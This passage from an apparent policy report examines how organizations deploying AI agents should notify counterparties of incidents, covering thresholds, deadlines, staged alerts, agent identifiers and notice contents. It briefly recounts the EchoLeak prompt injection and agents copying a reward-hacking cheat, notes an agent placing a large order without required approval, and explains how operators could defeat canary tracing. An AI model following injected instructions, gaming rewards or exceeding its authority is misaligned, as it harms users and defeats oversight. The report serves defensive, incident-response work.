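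Several incidents can also trigger a notice together. EU rules require financial firms to combine related computer incidents with the same root cause before checking the total against a threshold. Gomez and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, since a thousand small incidents with one cause may amount to a serious one. They judge near misses by a separate criterion. In one of their test cases, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was low, but an attacker could have done a lot with the tokens, so the case produced an alert.

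The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five were escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. This is a useful way to find cases that a rule would miss, but it provides little evidence about overload. All ten incidents were notable enough for the researchers to choose them, so the test can't show how many of 10,000 routine anomalies would set off the same triggers. The researchers acknowledge that different assessors might have classified some of the incidents differently.

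The soap order meets two of the three conditions for an early trigger. There is little time before the trucks leave, and no company can see both the unit mistake and the hospitals without soap. The third condition, severe and irreversible harm, is unlikely to be met. That condition makes sense for an international response, which takes up the time of several governments, but a message to a warehouse takes a few minutes. A rule for counterparties can drop the third condition and require notice before anyone knows how bad the harm will be.

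### Direct notices and pooled reports

The arguments for a low threshold and for a high one partly concern different recipients. A counterparty needs to hear quickly about the few events that affect it, while someone looking for patterns needs reports of many small events but seldom needs them the same day. A rule can therefore set a high threshold for immediate notices to counterparties and a low one for later reports to those looking for patterns.

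At the first level, an organization sends a direct notice when it learns that its agent has given a counterparty wrong information, placed a mistaken order with the counterparty, or done something unintended on the counterparty's systems. The notice is required regardless of the size of the loss, whether the agent had permission, or what it was trying to do. No notice is necessary if the counterparty's software automatically refused the message. A correction that gives the reason counts as the notice, so a retailer that cancels an order and writes "our agent confused bottles with cases" has met this requirement.

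At the second level, each organization periodically reports its near misses to a marketplace or an exchange, grouped by cause, along with the number of orders its agents handled so that rates can be calculated. For example, if a marketplace's members report 15 unit mix-ups in 100,000 orders one quarter and 60 in 110,000 the next, the rate has risen from 1.5 to about 5.5 per 10,000 orders, even if no member had more than two. The marketplace can then ask whether the affected members use the same software. Banks already monitor fraud similarly, comparing losses with a normal level and raising an alert when they exceed a set limit. Gomez and colleagues propose this method for AI harms that continue without a clear beginning, but warn that a normal level means little until there are enough incidents and everyone counts them the same way. Members would have to agree, for example, on whether an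 automatically refused order counts as a near miss.

Splitting the reports also reduces overload. Return to the 10,000 anomalies, and suppose that 1,000 of them reached a counterparty's systems, including 80 of the 100 that matter. With the original test, the company would send this many direct notices:

0.90 × 80 + 0.05 × 920 = 72 + 46 = 118

About 61% of the events that trigger a notice would matter, compared with 15% before. The other 467 flagged events, including 18 that matter, would go into the pooled report. This improvement assumes that events that reach a counterparty are much more likely to matter, which seems reasonable, but nobody has measured it.

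A company could try to pass off serious events as near misses so that they end up in the quarterly report, but both sides' traces can at least confirm whether a message reached the counterparty. Delay is a bigger weakness. If a faulty update makes an agent confuse units, the same fault may hit dozens of other suppliers before the quarter ends. An organization that finds a fault likely to recur elsewhere should report it to the exchange at once, even if it hasn't caused harm yet. The rule could also have its own version of the smallpox list, for cases such as an agent that still holds working passwords to another company's systems or one that its operator can't stop.

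### The soap order under a money threshold

Many drafters would find it natural to require notice above a certain loss. The EU's financial rules, for example, use a limit of €100,000 as one of several tests. Suppose a rule for agents requires notice of any loss above $25,000, and the soap order ends with these costs:

| Organization | Cost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Fees for returning the soap | $9,000 |
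| Supplier | Lost sales and storage | $14,000 |
| Carrier | Trucks that run empty | $6,000 |
| Hospitals | Soap bought elsewhere at short notice | $8,000 |
| Total | | $37,000 |

The four organizations' combined loss is well above the limit, but none of them has to notify anyone. Financial firms add together the losses from related incidents, which works when one firm has all the figures. Here each organization knows only its own loss, so they would have to tell one another about the incident to find out that they had a duty to do so. Lowering the limit to $5,000 would require all four to give notice, but only after the money had been lost.

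Under the two-level rule, the retailer must notify the supplier as soon as it learns about the unit mistake. A notice sent on Monday afternoon might concern 1,200 reserved cases and no loss. If the warehouse clerk queries the order first and the retailer corrects it, the supplier already knows, so both companies record the event only in their pooled reports.

The rule does nothing while the retailer is unaware of its mistake, and the supplier has no error of its own to report. It also doesn't cover the version of the case where repeated discounts drive up a correct order, because each agent does what its owner intended. For these cases the companies need a trigger that doesn't depend on anyone knowing about a mistake. They could agree that whenever an order exceeds five times the customer's usual quantity, a person at the supplier asks a person at the retailer to confirm it. If a customer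 that normally buys 100 cases ordered 1,200, the supplier would ask on Monday. Some of the orders flagged this way would be genuine bulk orders, and the companies can raise the limit if that happens too often.

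## How long the notification window should be

A notification deadline consists of a window, such as 72 hours, and an event that starts the clock. A company can meet a very short deadline and still send its notice late if the clock starts late.

### When the clock starts

Depending on the rule, the notification window can start when the incident happens (occurrence), when software or a person picks up a sign of it (detection), when someone responsible understands what has gone wrong (awareness), or when the organization decides that the event meets the legal threshold (a qualifying finding).

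Suppose the retailer's agent places the mistaken soap order at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the retailer's monitoring software flags the quantity at 2 p.m. An employee reads the alert at 10 a.m. on Tuesday and sees that the agent confused bottles with cases. The retailer's lawyers decide at 4 p.m. on Thursday that the event requires a notice.

| Clock starts at | Time | Latest notice with a 4-hour window | Latest notice with a 72-hour window |
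|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Monday, 9 a.m. | Monday, 1 p.m. | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| Detection | Monday, 2 p.m. | Monday, 6 p.m. | Thursday, 2 p.m. |
| Awareness | Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Tuesday, 2 p.m. | Friday, 10 a.m. |
| Qualifying finding | Thursday, 4 p.m. | Thursday, 8 p.m. | Sunday, 4 p.m. |

If the lawyers reach their finding 74 hours after detection, a four-hour window that starts at the finding ends six hours later than a 72-hour window that starts at detection. Notices sent within either window could still come too late if the trucks leave at 9 a.m. on Thursday.

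Starting the notification window when the incident occurs is less safe for the supplier than it looks, because nobody can meet a deadline for an event they don't know about. In this example, the four-hour window would close an hour before the software flagged anything.

If the notification window starts at detection, the companies are unlikely to argue later about when it started, because software records the time. But a company that monitors its agents closely would start many more windows than one that barely monitors them, and most of its alerts would be false. Starting the window when someone becomes aware of the mistake avoids this problem, but the rule must then specify whose awareness counts. If only a manager's counts, an engineer could know about the mistake for days before the window starts.

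If the notification window starts only when a company finds that an incident qualifies, the recipient avoids many false alarms, but the company controls its own deadline. It can gain time by postponing the meeting where its lawyers would make that finding.

### Deadlines in other fields

Several industries already have deadlines for reporting incidents. *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2021) sets one for US banks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will cover organizations such as power and water companies, and a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule (SEC, 2023) covers publicly traded companies. In Europe, the NIS2 directive covers essential services such as energy, transport and healthcare, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)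 covers banks, insurers and other financial firms.

| Rule | Who tells whom | Clock starts at | Window | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rule | Banks tell their regulator | Finding that the incident qualifies | 36 hours | In force since 2022 |
| US bank rule | Service providers tell banks | Finding that the incident qualifies | "As soon as possible" | In force since 2022 |
| NIS2 | Essential services tell national authorities | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report within a month of that notice | EU countries had to adopt it by October 2024 |
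| DORA | Financial firms tell their regulator | Classification as a major incident, or awareness | 4 hours after classification and at most 24 hours after awareness; later reports follow | Has applied since January 2025 |
| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure companies tell the US cybersecurity agency, CISA | Reasonable belief that a qualifying incident has occurred | 72 hours | Final rule still pending in November 2026 |
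| SEC rule | Public companies tell investors | Finding that the incident is material | Four business days | In force, though trade associations want to repeal it |

The SEC's deadline shows how much it matters when the clock starts. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, the four business days begin only when the company determines that the incident is material. An incident is material if it would matter to investors. The company must decide this "without unreasonable delay", but *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a company that sells data on SEC filings, notes that the discovery, the decision and the filing can be days or weeks apart. Suppose a company discovers an intruder on Monday, March 2, and determines that the incident is material on Thursday, March 19. It can file as late as Wednesday, March 25,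 23 days after discovery. A 72-hour clock that started at discovery would have run out on March 5.

This timing may suit investors, who want to know what an incident will cost the company. Even so, many companies tell investors about an incident without first determining that it is material. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* counts 41 companies that had disclosed a new incident since April 2024. Of these, 26 used a voluntary section of the form and 15 used the mandatory one.

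CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting window starts earlier. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *CIRCIA Final Rule*, it runs from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, even if its investigation hasn't confirmed this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) instead describes it as running from "discovery". These descriptions could give deadlines two days apart if an engineer discovered a strange login on Monday but had no reason until Wednesday to think it was part of a serious attack.

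Neither deadline binds these companies yet. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, a year after Congress's deadline for finishing it. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

*Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes upcoming rules that will give government contractors 72 hours to report a breach. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (Ampyx Cyber, 2026) notes that a single incident at a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. A rule for agents would add another deadline, so its window should start from a time that companies already record, such as the time of an alert.

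DORA's combination of two limits is the most useful for agents. The limit of four hours after classification makes a firm act quickly once it knows how serious an incident is, and the limit of 24 hours after awareness discourages it from delaying classification. However, a firm that classifies an incident as major only after the 24 hours have passed still gets another four hours from then.

### The duty of service providers to warn banks

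The bank rule is the closest existing model for agents because it requires one company to notify another. Many banks rely on outside companies to process payments or run their main software. If such a provider determines that an incident has seriously disrupted its service to a bank for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to, it must tell the bank as soon as possible. The four hours refer to the length of the disruption, not a deadline for the notice, so a payment processor that sees at 10 a.m. that repairs will take all day must warn the affected banks right away.

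The regulators had first proposed a stricter rule, which would have required providers to notify banks "immediately" of any incident they believed in good faith could disrupt service for four hours. Some commenters feared that this would produce many inaccurate notices. Others supported immediate notice, and one argued that security incidents take longer to identify than outages, which are obvious at once.

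In the final rule, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC give providers time to work out how serious a disruption is, but expect quick notice after that. They rejected windows of 36 and 72 hours because they did not think a provider could or should wait that long to tell a bank about a serious disruption. They also excluded planned maintenance that the provider had already announced, unless it goes beyond the announcement.

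A provider only has to tell the bank what it knows about the outage. The bank works out how the outage affects it and whether it has to notify its own regulator. Suppose a payment processor warns a bank at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, and at 2 p.m. the bank determines that a large share of its customers can't make payments. The bank then has until 2 a.m. on Thursday to notify the regulator. The bank, which can reroute payments, may therefore hear about the outage 40 hours before the regulator does.

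Banks often learn of an outage from their own customers before the provider contacts them. The regulators still kept the notification duty because a bank that knows a service is down doesn't know how far the problem extends. Similarly, the soap supplier's warehouse clerk may notice that the quantity in an order is unusual, but only the retailer can confirm that its agent used the wrong unit.

The duty applies whatever the contract between the bank and the provider requires, although a notice given under the contract counts if it meets the rule's standard. The regulators had examined such contracts and knew that many already required notice as soon as possible. The rule carries over less well to agents, because a phrase like "as soon as possible" works better when a regulator can examine both companies and their contracts. A retailer and a soap supplier have no such examiner, so they also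 need a deadline in hours.

The bank rule may already cover some failures of AI agents. Venkataraman (2026), in *The Interagency 36-Hour Computer-Security Incident Notification Rule Applied to Bank AI Systems*, argues that a company supplying the model behind a bank's agent can reasonably count as a service provider. An agent that gives many customers wrong information about their accounts could also cause an incident that the bank must report. Venkataraman's company builds such agents for banks, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the rule does cover accidents as well as attacks. The rule's examples include a failed system upgrade that locks out customers.

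Venkataraman also warns that a bank can't take 96 hours to make a finding and then claim another 36 to notify regulators, since they may ask whether the finding took too long. The company's customers came closest to missing the deadline when a vendor warned them later than its contract required and they had to wait for the vendor's facts. These banks apparently measure their 36 hours from detection, which is stricter than the rule requires. Their experience suggests that a late notice from one company delays every notice that depends on it.

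### What a delay costs

An agent that places 200 faulty orders an hour places 800 more during a four-hour wait and 14,400 more during a 72-hour wait. If each order costs $15 to reverse, the costs are:

| Wait | Additional faulty orders | Cost of reversing them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 800 | $12,000 |
| 24 hours | 4,800 | $72,000 |
| 36 hours | 7,200 | $108,000 |
| 72 hours | 14,400 | $216,000 |

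This calculation assumes that the agent keeps ordering until the notice arrives. A retailer that discovers a fault in its own agent can stop it immediately. A late notice then adds no new orders, although the supplier will continue to fill the old ones. The calculation fits better when one organization finds the fault and another has to stop the agent. For example, a developer might discover that an update makes purchasing agents confuse units, while dozens of deployers are still using it.

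An early notice is also more likely to be a false alarm. Let p be the chance that a suspected fault is real, L the loss that an early notice would avoid, and C the cost of a false alarm, such as staff time and a late delivery. Early notice costs less on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If an agent places 200 faulty orders an hour, sending notice after four hours instead of 72 avoids 13,600 of them, or $204,000. If a false alarm costs $2,000, the company should send the notice even if there is only about a 1% chance that the fault is real. If the agent places only one faulty order an hour, early notice avoids 68 orders, or $1,020. The company would then need to be about 66% sure of the fault before sending notice, so it would make sense to investigate first. A single window for all agents will be too long for fast trades or too short for slow ones.

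The cost of a short window also depends on the threshold for reporting. The bank regulators expected about 150 qualifying incidents a year among roughly 5,000 banks and other depository institutions. They estimated that each notice would cost at most $600 in staff time, or at most $90,000 a year for the whole industry. They kept the number of incidents low partly by changing the threshold from incidents that "could" disrupt a bank to those "reasonably likely" to do so. Several banks and trade groups had asked for 48 or 72 hours, and one asked for at least five business days for banks with under $20 billion in assets. The regulators kept the limit at 36 hours because the notice requires no analysis and has no set form.

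Slides from a May 2026 NIST workshop warn about reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The same reasoning addresses much of this concern, because an organization needs very little analysis to send a notice only asking a supplier to hold an order.

Trade associations make a stronger objection to the SEC's deadline. According to LexBlog, they argue that it leads companies to disclose too early, gives investors less useful information, and exposes companies to class actions over incomplete filings. Companies can leave out what they don't yet know, but according to The Art of Service's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule*, they must identify the missing information and add it within four business days of getting it. Shareholders can still sue over the first filing. A private notice to a supplier carries less of this risk because it doesn't affect the share price.

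Research on data breaches can't settle whether a four-hour or a 72-hour notification window is better, because Kesari's estimate is based on deadlines that were mostly 45 to 90 days.

### Deadlines for software vulnerabilities

Some direct evidence on deadlines comes from software security. Researchers who privately report a vulnerability to the software's maker usually give the maker a fixed period to release a repair, called a patch, before they publish the details. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles many such reports, normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for vulnerabilities, normally allows 90.

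Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that once a vulnerability was public, a vendor that hadn't yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment as before. This is evidence that publicity pressures vendors to patch faster, but it doesn't identify the best deadline.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) uses a mathematical model to study the deadline for patching. In the model, software makers usually patch later than would be best for society, so whoever sets the deadline should shorten it to make them patch sooner. The model also shows that more time doesn't always produce a better patch. The maker can have longer if users can protect themselves in the meantime, for example by switching off the faulty feature.

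These long periods make sense because attackers can read a public warning too. A private notice about a mistaken soap order gives attackers nothing to exploit, so there is no similar reason to wait 45 days. But if the incident involves a malicious instruction that other people could copy, the companies that received it need to know immediately, while publishing how it works can wait until those companies have protected their agents.

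In July 2025, Project Zero also began a trial in which it publishes the name of the affected product and the maker's deadline about a week after reporting a vulnerability, but keeps the technical details private.

### A notice in stages

A company that can send more than one notice can send one quickly and a more accurate one later. NIS2 and DORA both require a short early notice and a fuller report later, and ComplianceHub.Wiki describes a similar duty under CIRCIA to send updates when a company learns something substantial. The SAFE draft also puts notice to the affected organizations well before a public report. Legislators clearly favor staged notices, but their preference doesn't prove that staged notices reduce losses.

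For agents, the stages could work as follows:

| Stage | Deadline | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Automated alert | Within minutes of detection | Puts a temporary hold on the order |
| Short factual notice | Four working hours after the alert, or after an employee learns of the problem, whichever comes first | Confirms or withdraws the alert |
| Analysis | 30 days after the factual notice, with earlier updates if important facts change | Explains the cause and the repair |

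An automated alert would help most before the counterparty's system confirms the order. In Vaid's experiments on reward hacking, far fewer agents copied a cheat after a warning if the shared record didn't yet show the cheat as accepted.

Automated alerts also create new risks. A supplier's agent might treat a held order as canceled and offer the stock to someone else, and the carrier's agent might then reassign the trucks. A competitor could also send false alerts to halt a rival's deliveries. The alert should therefore come from a verified sender and do nothing except pause the order. The pause should end at the deadline for the factual notice, unless an employee of the sender confirms the problem.

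Counting only working hours gives small companies a realistic deadline, and the temporary hold protects the supplier overnight. But a working-hours deadline doesn't suit agents that trade around the clock and make payments that clear within minutes. Their owners need staff on call, or software that can stop the agent without waiting for an employee.

The companies can work out the longest useful window from the moment when the harm becomes hard to reverse:

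longest window = time until the harm is hard to reverse − time to detection − time the recipient needs to act

Suppose the supplier will turn away the hospitals at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, 30 hours after the soap order. Detection takes five hours, and the supplier needs three hours to release the stock:

30 − 5 − 3 = 22 hours

The supplier therefore has to hear by noon on Tuesday. A 72-hour window from detection would end more than two days too late. If the only concern were the trucks, which leave 72 hours after the order, the window could be as long as 64 hours. A trade can have several such moments, and the earliest serious one should set the deadline.

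### The soap order with staged notices

Under the staged rule, the retailer's software sends an alert soon after it flags the order at 2 p.m. on Monday. The supplier's system pauses the order and stops offering discounts on it, and the carrier's system pauses its search for trucks. By then the supplier has reserved 1,200 cases but has not yet turned away any hospitals.

The retailer closes at 5 p.m. and opens at 9 a.m., so its four working hours end at 10 a.m. on Tuesday. By then, an employee has to check the alert and confirm that the retailer needs 100 cases. The supplier then has five hours to release the other 1,100 cases before it would have to turn the hospitals away. The retailer can explain later how its agent confused the units.

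If the order is correct, the retailer withdraws the alert and the supplier loses less than a day. If nobody at the retailer reads the alert, the pause ends at 10 a.m. and the agents continue. The supplier can reduce this risk by calling the retailer before it resumes an unusually large order.

The schedule doesn't help if the retailer's software never flags the order. The four-hour clock then starts when an employee notices the mistake, which may be after the trucks arrive. Shortening the window to one hour would make almost no difference, while a simple check on order sizes could catch the mistake days earlier.

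### Whether an early alert should count as an admission

If a supplier could use an automated alert as proof of the retailer's fault, the retailer's lawyers would want to review each alert before it went out. That review could take longer than the whole four-hour window. The software also can't determine who is legally responsible, since it has detected only that an order looks wrong.

Existing rules protect organizations that send notices in several ways. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC generally don't expect to act against a bank that sends a notice by mistake, and a bank can update its notice if it was too cautious. Under NIS2, notifying must not in itself increase a company's liability. CIRCIA goes further and keeps the report and any documents created solely to prepare it out of court, but it does not protect other records, such as the original logs.

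Full immunity for everything connected with an alert would go too far. A retailer could send an alert with every order and later argue that it had warned the supplier. It could also continue to run an agent it knew was faulty, then try to keep the evidence out of court because it had appeared in an alert.

A better rule would prevent anyone from using the alert to prove fault, but let both companies use it to prove when the supplier received a warning. They would need the time of the warning to work out which losses the supplier could still have avoided. The supplier could still use the order, the agent's trace and the retailer's messages to show that the retailer's agent made the mistake.

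The retailer and the supplier can agree to this in their contract, but without legislation the agreement wouldn't bind the hospitals or a regulator. Even so, an alert containing only the order number and a request to hold the shipment gives an outsider little to use against the retailer.

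## Whom to notify and what the notice should contain

An agent's deployer may not know whom the agent dealt with, and the harmed organization may not know whose agent it was. By contrast, a company that loses a customer database usually knows whose data was in it.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of split evidence. A victim such as Hugging Face can see an agent's actions and network addresses, but has no standard way to identify the company hosting the agent's model from the traffic. That company has logs tied to a customer account, but can't easily tell which of its many simultaneous sessions was responsible.

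Direct trading partners are easier to find. The retailer's trace lists every company its purchasing agent wrote to, so the retailer can warn the supplier and the carrier about the soap order. The retailer can't warn the hospitals, because only the supplier knows it turned them away. The simplest rule is that each organization notifies those its agent dealt with and asks them to pass the warning on. This can be slow. If a faulty offer has passed through five companies and each takes four hours to warn the next, the last one hears after 16 hours.

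### Agent identifiers

An identifier that travels with an agent would let a counterparty find its deployer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as traceable identity, which lets a counterparty check whom it is dealing with, investigators later link an action to a particular agent, and someone intervene when the agent malfunctions. To support this, the model's developer vouches for the model and announces major changes to it, the agent's developer builds the system that issues credentials, and the deployer keeps the credentials up to date.

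To decide whom to notify about an agent, an organization needs to know whom the agent acts for, as well as which model it runs on. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a network's logs show an agent that identifies itself as a version of Claude. Another company, rather than Anthropic, may have sent it. Reid and colleagues want each running copy of an agent to have a lasting identifier linked to the organization it acts for. If two retailers use the same purchasing software, a supplier could then tell which of them to call.

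Such identifiers were still rare in late 2026. The security vendor Arkose Labs found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented, though the figure depends on how the vendor sorts sessions (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). Some cloud-based agents sign their traffic, while others work inside a customer's ordinary browser or app and may look exactly like the customer, according to *Know Your Agent*, a consultancy's briefing for managers (Loosemore, 2026). Standards are also unfinished. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, where working groups were still discussing the difference between identifying a piece of software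 and identifying one running copy of it.

Flanagan also warns that identifiers could let different services combine what they know about a person. A request for a flight might reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the traveler's employer doesn't know about. Businesses have a similar worry because suppliers could combine their records of everything a retailer buys. A marketplace could reduce this risk by giving the retailer's agent a different identifier for each supplier and keeping the list that connects them. The soap supplier could then reach the retailer through the marketplace, but couldn't match the retailer's soap orders with its orders from a paper supplier.

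### Tracing an agent that has no identifier

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents that don't disclose whose they are. It uses a "canary", a distinctive signal placed in something the agent will read:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places a canary where the agent will read it, for example an invented reference code in a support message, and notes the time.
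3. It asks the companies that host AI models to search their logs for the canary within a short period around that time.
4. A company that finds a match identifies the customer account. It can then warn the customer, suspend the account or respond to a legal request.

Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with an exact code when the operator isn't trying to hide. Any long enough piece of text that the agent read can serve as the code, even if nobody planted it, as long as no other session contained it at the time. The supplier's order confirmation might therefore be enough to trace the purchasing agent after the fact.

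An operator that wants to hide can have software reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys the code. For these cases, the canary is a combination of features that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, topic and way of speaking. Suppose the authorized body secretly picks five of 30 possible features, and a match requires three. To avoid a match, the operator has to suppress at least three of the five without knowing which they are. To be certain of success, it would have to suppress 28 of the 30, but the agent needs much of that information to do its task.

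The method can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on its own machines, and it depends on hosting companies keeping logs and agreeing to search them. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer some approved customers agreements under which the companies store no inputs or outputs by default. A search would find nothing for those customers. A match identifies an account, which is a good place to send a notice, but it doesn't show who was at fault.

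### Contact points and forwarding

Even a company that knows whose agent it dealt with may not know where to send a notice. OpenAI sent its message about the Medicare portal to a general public inbox. Many AI companies offer researchers who find flaws only an email address, according to Longpre and Appel in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Websites can already publish a security contact in a standard file called security.txt, and a deployer could list a contact for agent incidents in the same way. The contact should be a staffed role with a phone number, because an employee's personal address stops working when they leave.

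Three field experiments from 2016 suggest that reaching the right person is a large part of the problem. They tested security notices to the operators of websites and networks:

- In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li and colleagues found that detailed messages sent directly to the operator worked best, though most recipients still did nothing.
- In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock and colleagues found that only a small fraction of their messages reached anyone responsible for the website. Owners who did read one were much more likely to fix the flaw.
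- In *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, Çetin and colleagues reported infected websites under the names of an individual, a university and an anti-malware organization. They found no evidence that a better-known sender led to more repairs.

These recipients had no relationship with the sender, and many may have lost little by leaving the flaw in place. A supplier has more reason to act when a regular customer contacts it about its own stock. Even so, the experiments show that sending a notice may not lead the recipient to act.

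Requiring platforms to forward notices would help when the sender doesn't know the recipient's name. The supplier could address a notice to "the operator of agent A17", and the marketplace would deliver it and confirm delivery without revealing the operator's identity. None of the laws and drafts that cover agent incidents clearly requires platforms to do this. The closest federal text is the October guidance on control incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists coordination with affected parties as a separate practice from notifying the government, but it is voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents.

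### FLARE-AI

One existing tool tries to send a single report to everyone who needs it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and eight of the systems coordinated with other organizations after receiving a report. A flaw in one model often exists in others, so a careful researcher may want to warn a dozen companies. Filling in all the forms could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

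FLARE-AI begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, since even sending such material can be illegal. Otherwise the form requires six fields and offers up to 30, showing only those that fit the case. It then produces a file that other software can read and suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, security agencies and incident databases. The reporter chooses among them or downloads the file, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

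FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. It doesn't format reports for particular regulators. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. A developer could learn from a FLARE-AI report that its model confuses units, but FLARE-AI can't identify which supplier is holding 1,200 cases of soap. A marketplace could copy the useful part of the design, which lets the sender fill in one form and decide who receives it.

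### What investigators need to know

A notice meant to help people explain an incident needs more information than one meant to help them stop it. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the task and surroundings, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent did with its information, such as overlooking something, misunderstanding it, choosing badly or carrying out a good choice incorrectly. The term "cognitive error" describes visible behavior and doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

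The soap order could have started in any of these ways:

| Possible cause | Kind | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffolding dropped the word "bottles" before the model saw the request | System | Scaffolding logs, list of recent software changes |
| The supplier's catalog gave a quantity without a unit | Contextual | The catalog entry as the agent received it |
| The agent received the right unit and still ordered cases | Cognitive | The agent's written reasoning, compared with its final order |

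All three causes produce the same order for 1,200 cases, but they need different repairs, and the second requires a repair by the supplier. The causes can also combine. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of cognitive errors, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

A public account of an incident may explain little about its cause. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private information. Outsiders know that Copilot's filters failed to stop this, but not whether the model misidentified the instructions as a user's request or identified them as suspicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and documentation of Microsoft's defenses.

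Ezell and colleagues separate what goes into a report from what a company keeps for investigators. A report names the exact model and system version, describes the tools, and includes activity logs with sensitive parts removed. The company keeps the complete logs for a set period, or longer if an investigation begins. Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, so a supplier that discovered a mistake after five weeks might ask for records that no longer existed.

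Pustozerova and colleagues extend this scheme, drawing on their 23 experts. They add four things that matter when agents deal with one another:

- **Autonomy**, both as designed and as exercised. An agent may be supposed to ask a person before large purchases and then make one without asking.
- **Delegation**, meaning the full chain from the person or agent that started the task to the one that acted, and whose permissions each used.
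- **Memory**, including what the agent read from it and wrote to it, since a false entry can cause an error weeks later.
- **Interaction**, including which agents took part, every message between them and the protocols they used.

Pustozerova and colleagues wrote the scheme for attacks on agents, but they expect its description of the agent to suit other incidents too. The scheme lists what experts consider useful, and nobody has yet shown that reports with these fields lead to better repairs. They leave open which fields should be mandatory. This matters a great deal for a small retailer, because completing the full list would take far longer than the four working hours allowed for a first notice.

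### The first notice

A first notice only has to let the recipient find the problem, limit it and ask questions. Suppose the retailer's software has already sent an automatic alert about the soap order, and an employee confirms the mistake at 9:40 a.m. on Tuesday. The notice to the supplier could read:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Sender | The retailer, with the name of the buyer on duty and the phone number in the supply contract |
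| Time and reference | Tuesday, 9:40 a.m.; confirms Monday's automatic alert |
| Agent | The purchasing agent's identifier, as it appears in the supplier's records |
| Affected dealings | Monday's 9 a.m. soap order and anything the agent has sent about it since |
| Known error | The order should be for 100 cases, not 1,200 |
| Request | Release 1,100 cases, and tell anyone you have turned away because of this order |
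| Agent's status | Unable to place orders since Monday afternoon |
| Records | Please keep all messages and logs about this order |
| Next update | Friday, or sooner if other orders are affected |

If the buyer has only two minutes, the fields needed to save the soap are the order, the error, the request and a phone number. The request to keep records also can't wait long, because routine deletion may already have started.

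Other recipients need different versions. The carrier has to know that the load will shrink from 1,200 cases to 100, but not what the retailer pays for soap. The agent's developer needs to know the model, its version and how the retailer accessed it, but doesn't need the order number. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms don't collect all of these details about the model.

### The fuller notice

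The later analysis can use the experts' fields, with the company deciding what to share outside from each one. For example, the retailer might find that its agent had a saved note to order soap by the case, and that the ordering tool accepted the number 1,200 without a unit.

| Field | What the supplier receives | What the retailer keeps for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Every message between the retailer's agent and the supplier's or carrier's, with times | Messages with other suppliers |
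| Delegation | The stock system started the order under the purchasing department's authority | Employees' names and login details |
| Autonomy | Large orders needed a buyer's approval, but the agent placed this one alone | The exact spending limit |
| Memory | The note about ordering by the case, and when the agent saved it | Notes on other products and prices |
| Tools | The ordering tool accepted a number without a unit | Passwords, access keys and full settings |
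| Reasoning | A summary of the step at which bottles became cases | The complete reasoning record |
| Cause and repair | The tool now rejects any quantity without a unit | Program code and test data |

The supplier can prepare the same table for its side, explaining how its agent handled the order and calculated the discount. The supplier could report that it turned away "other customers" without naming the hospitals.

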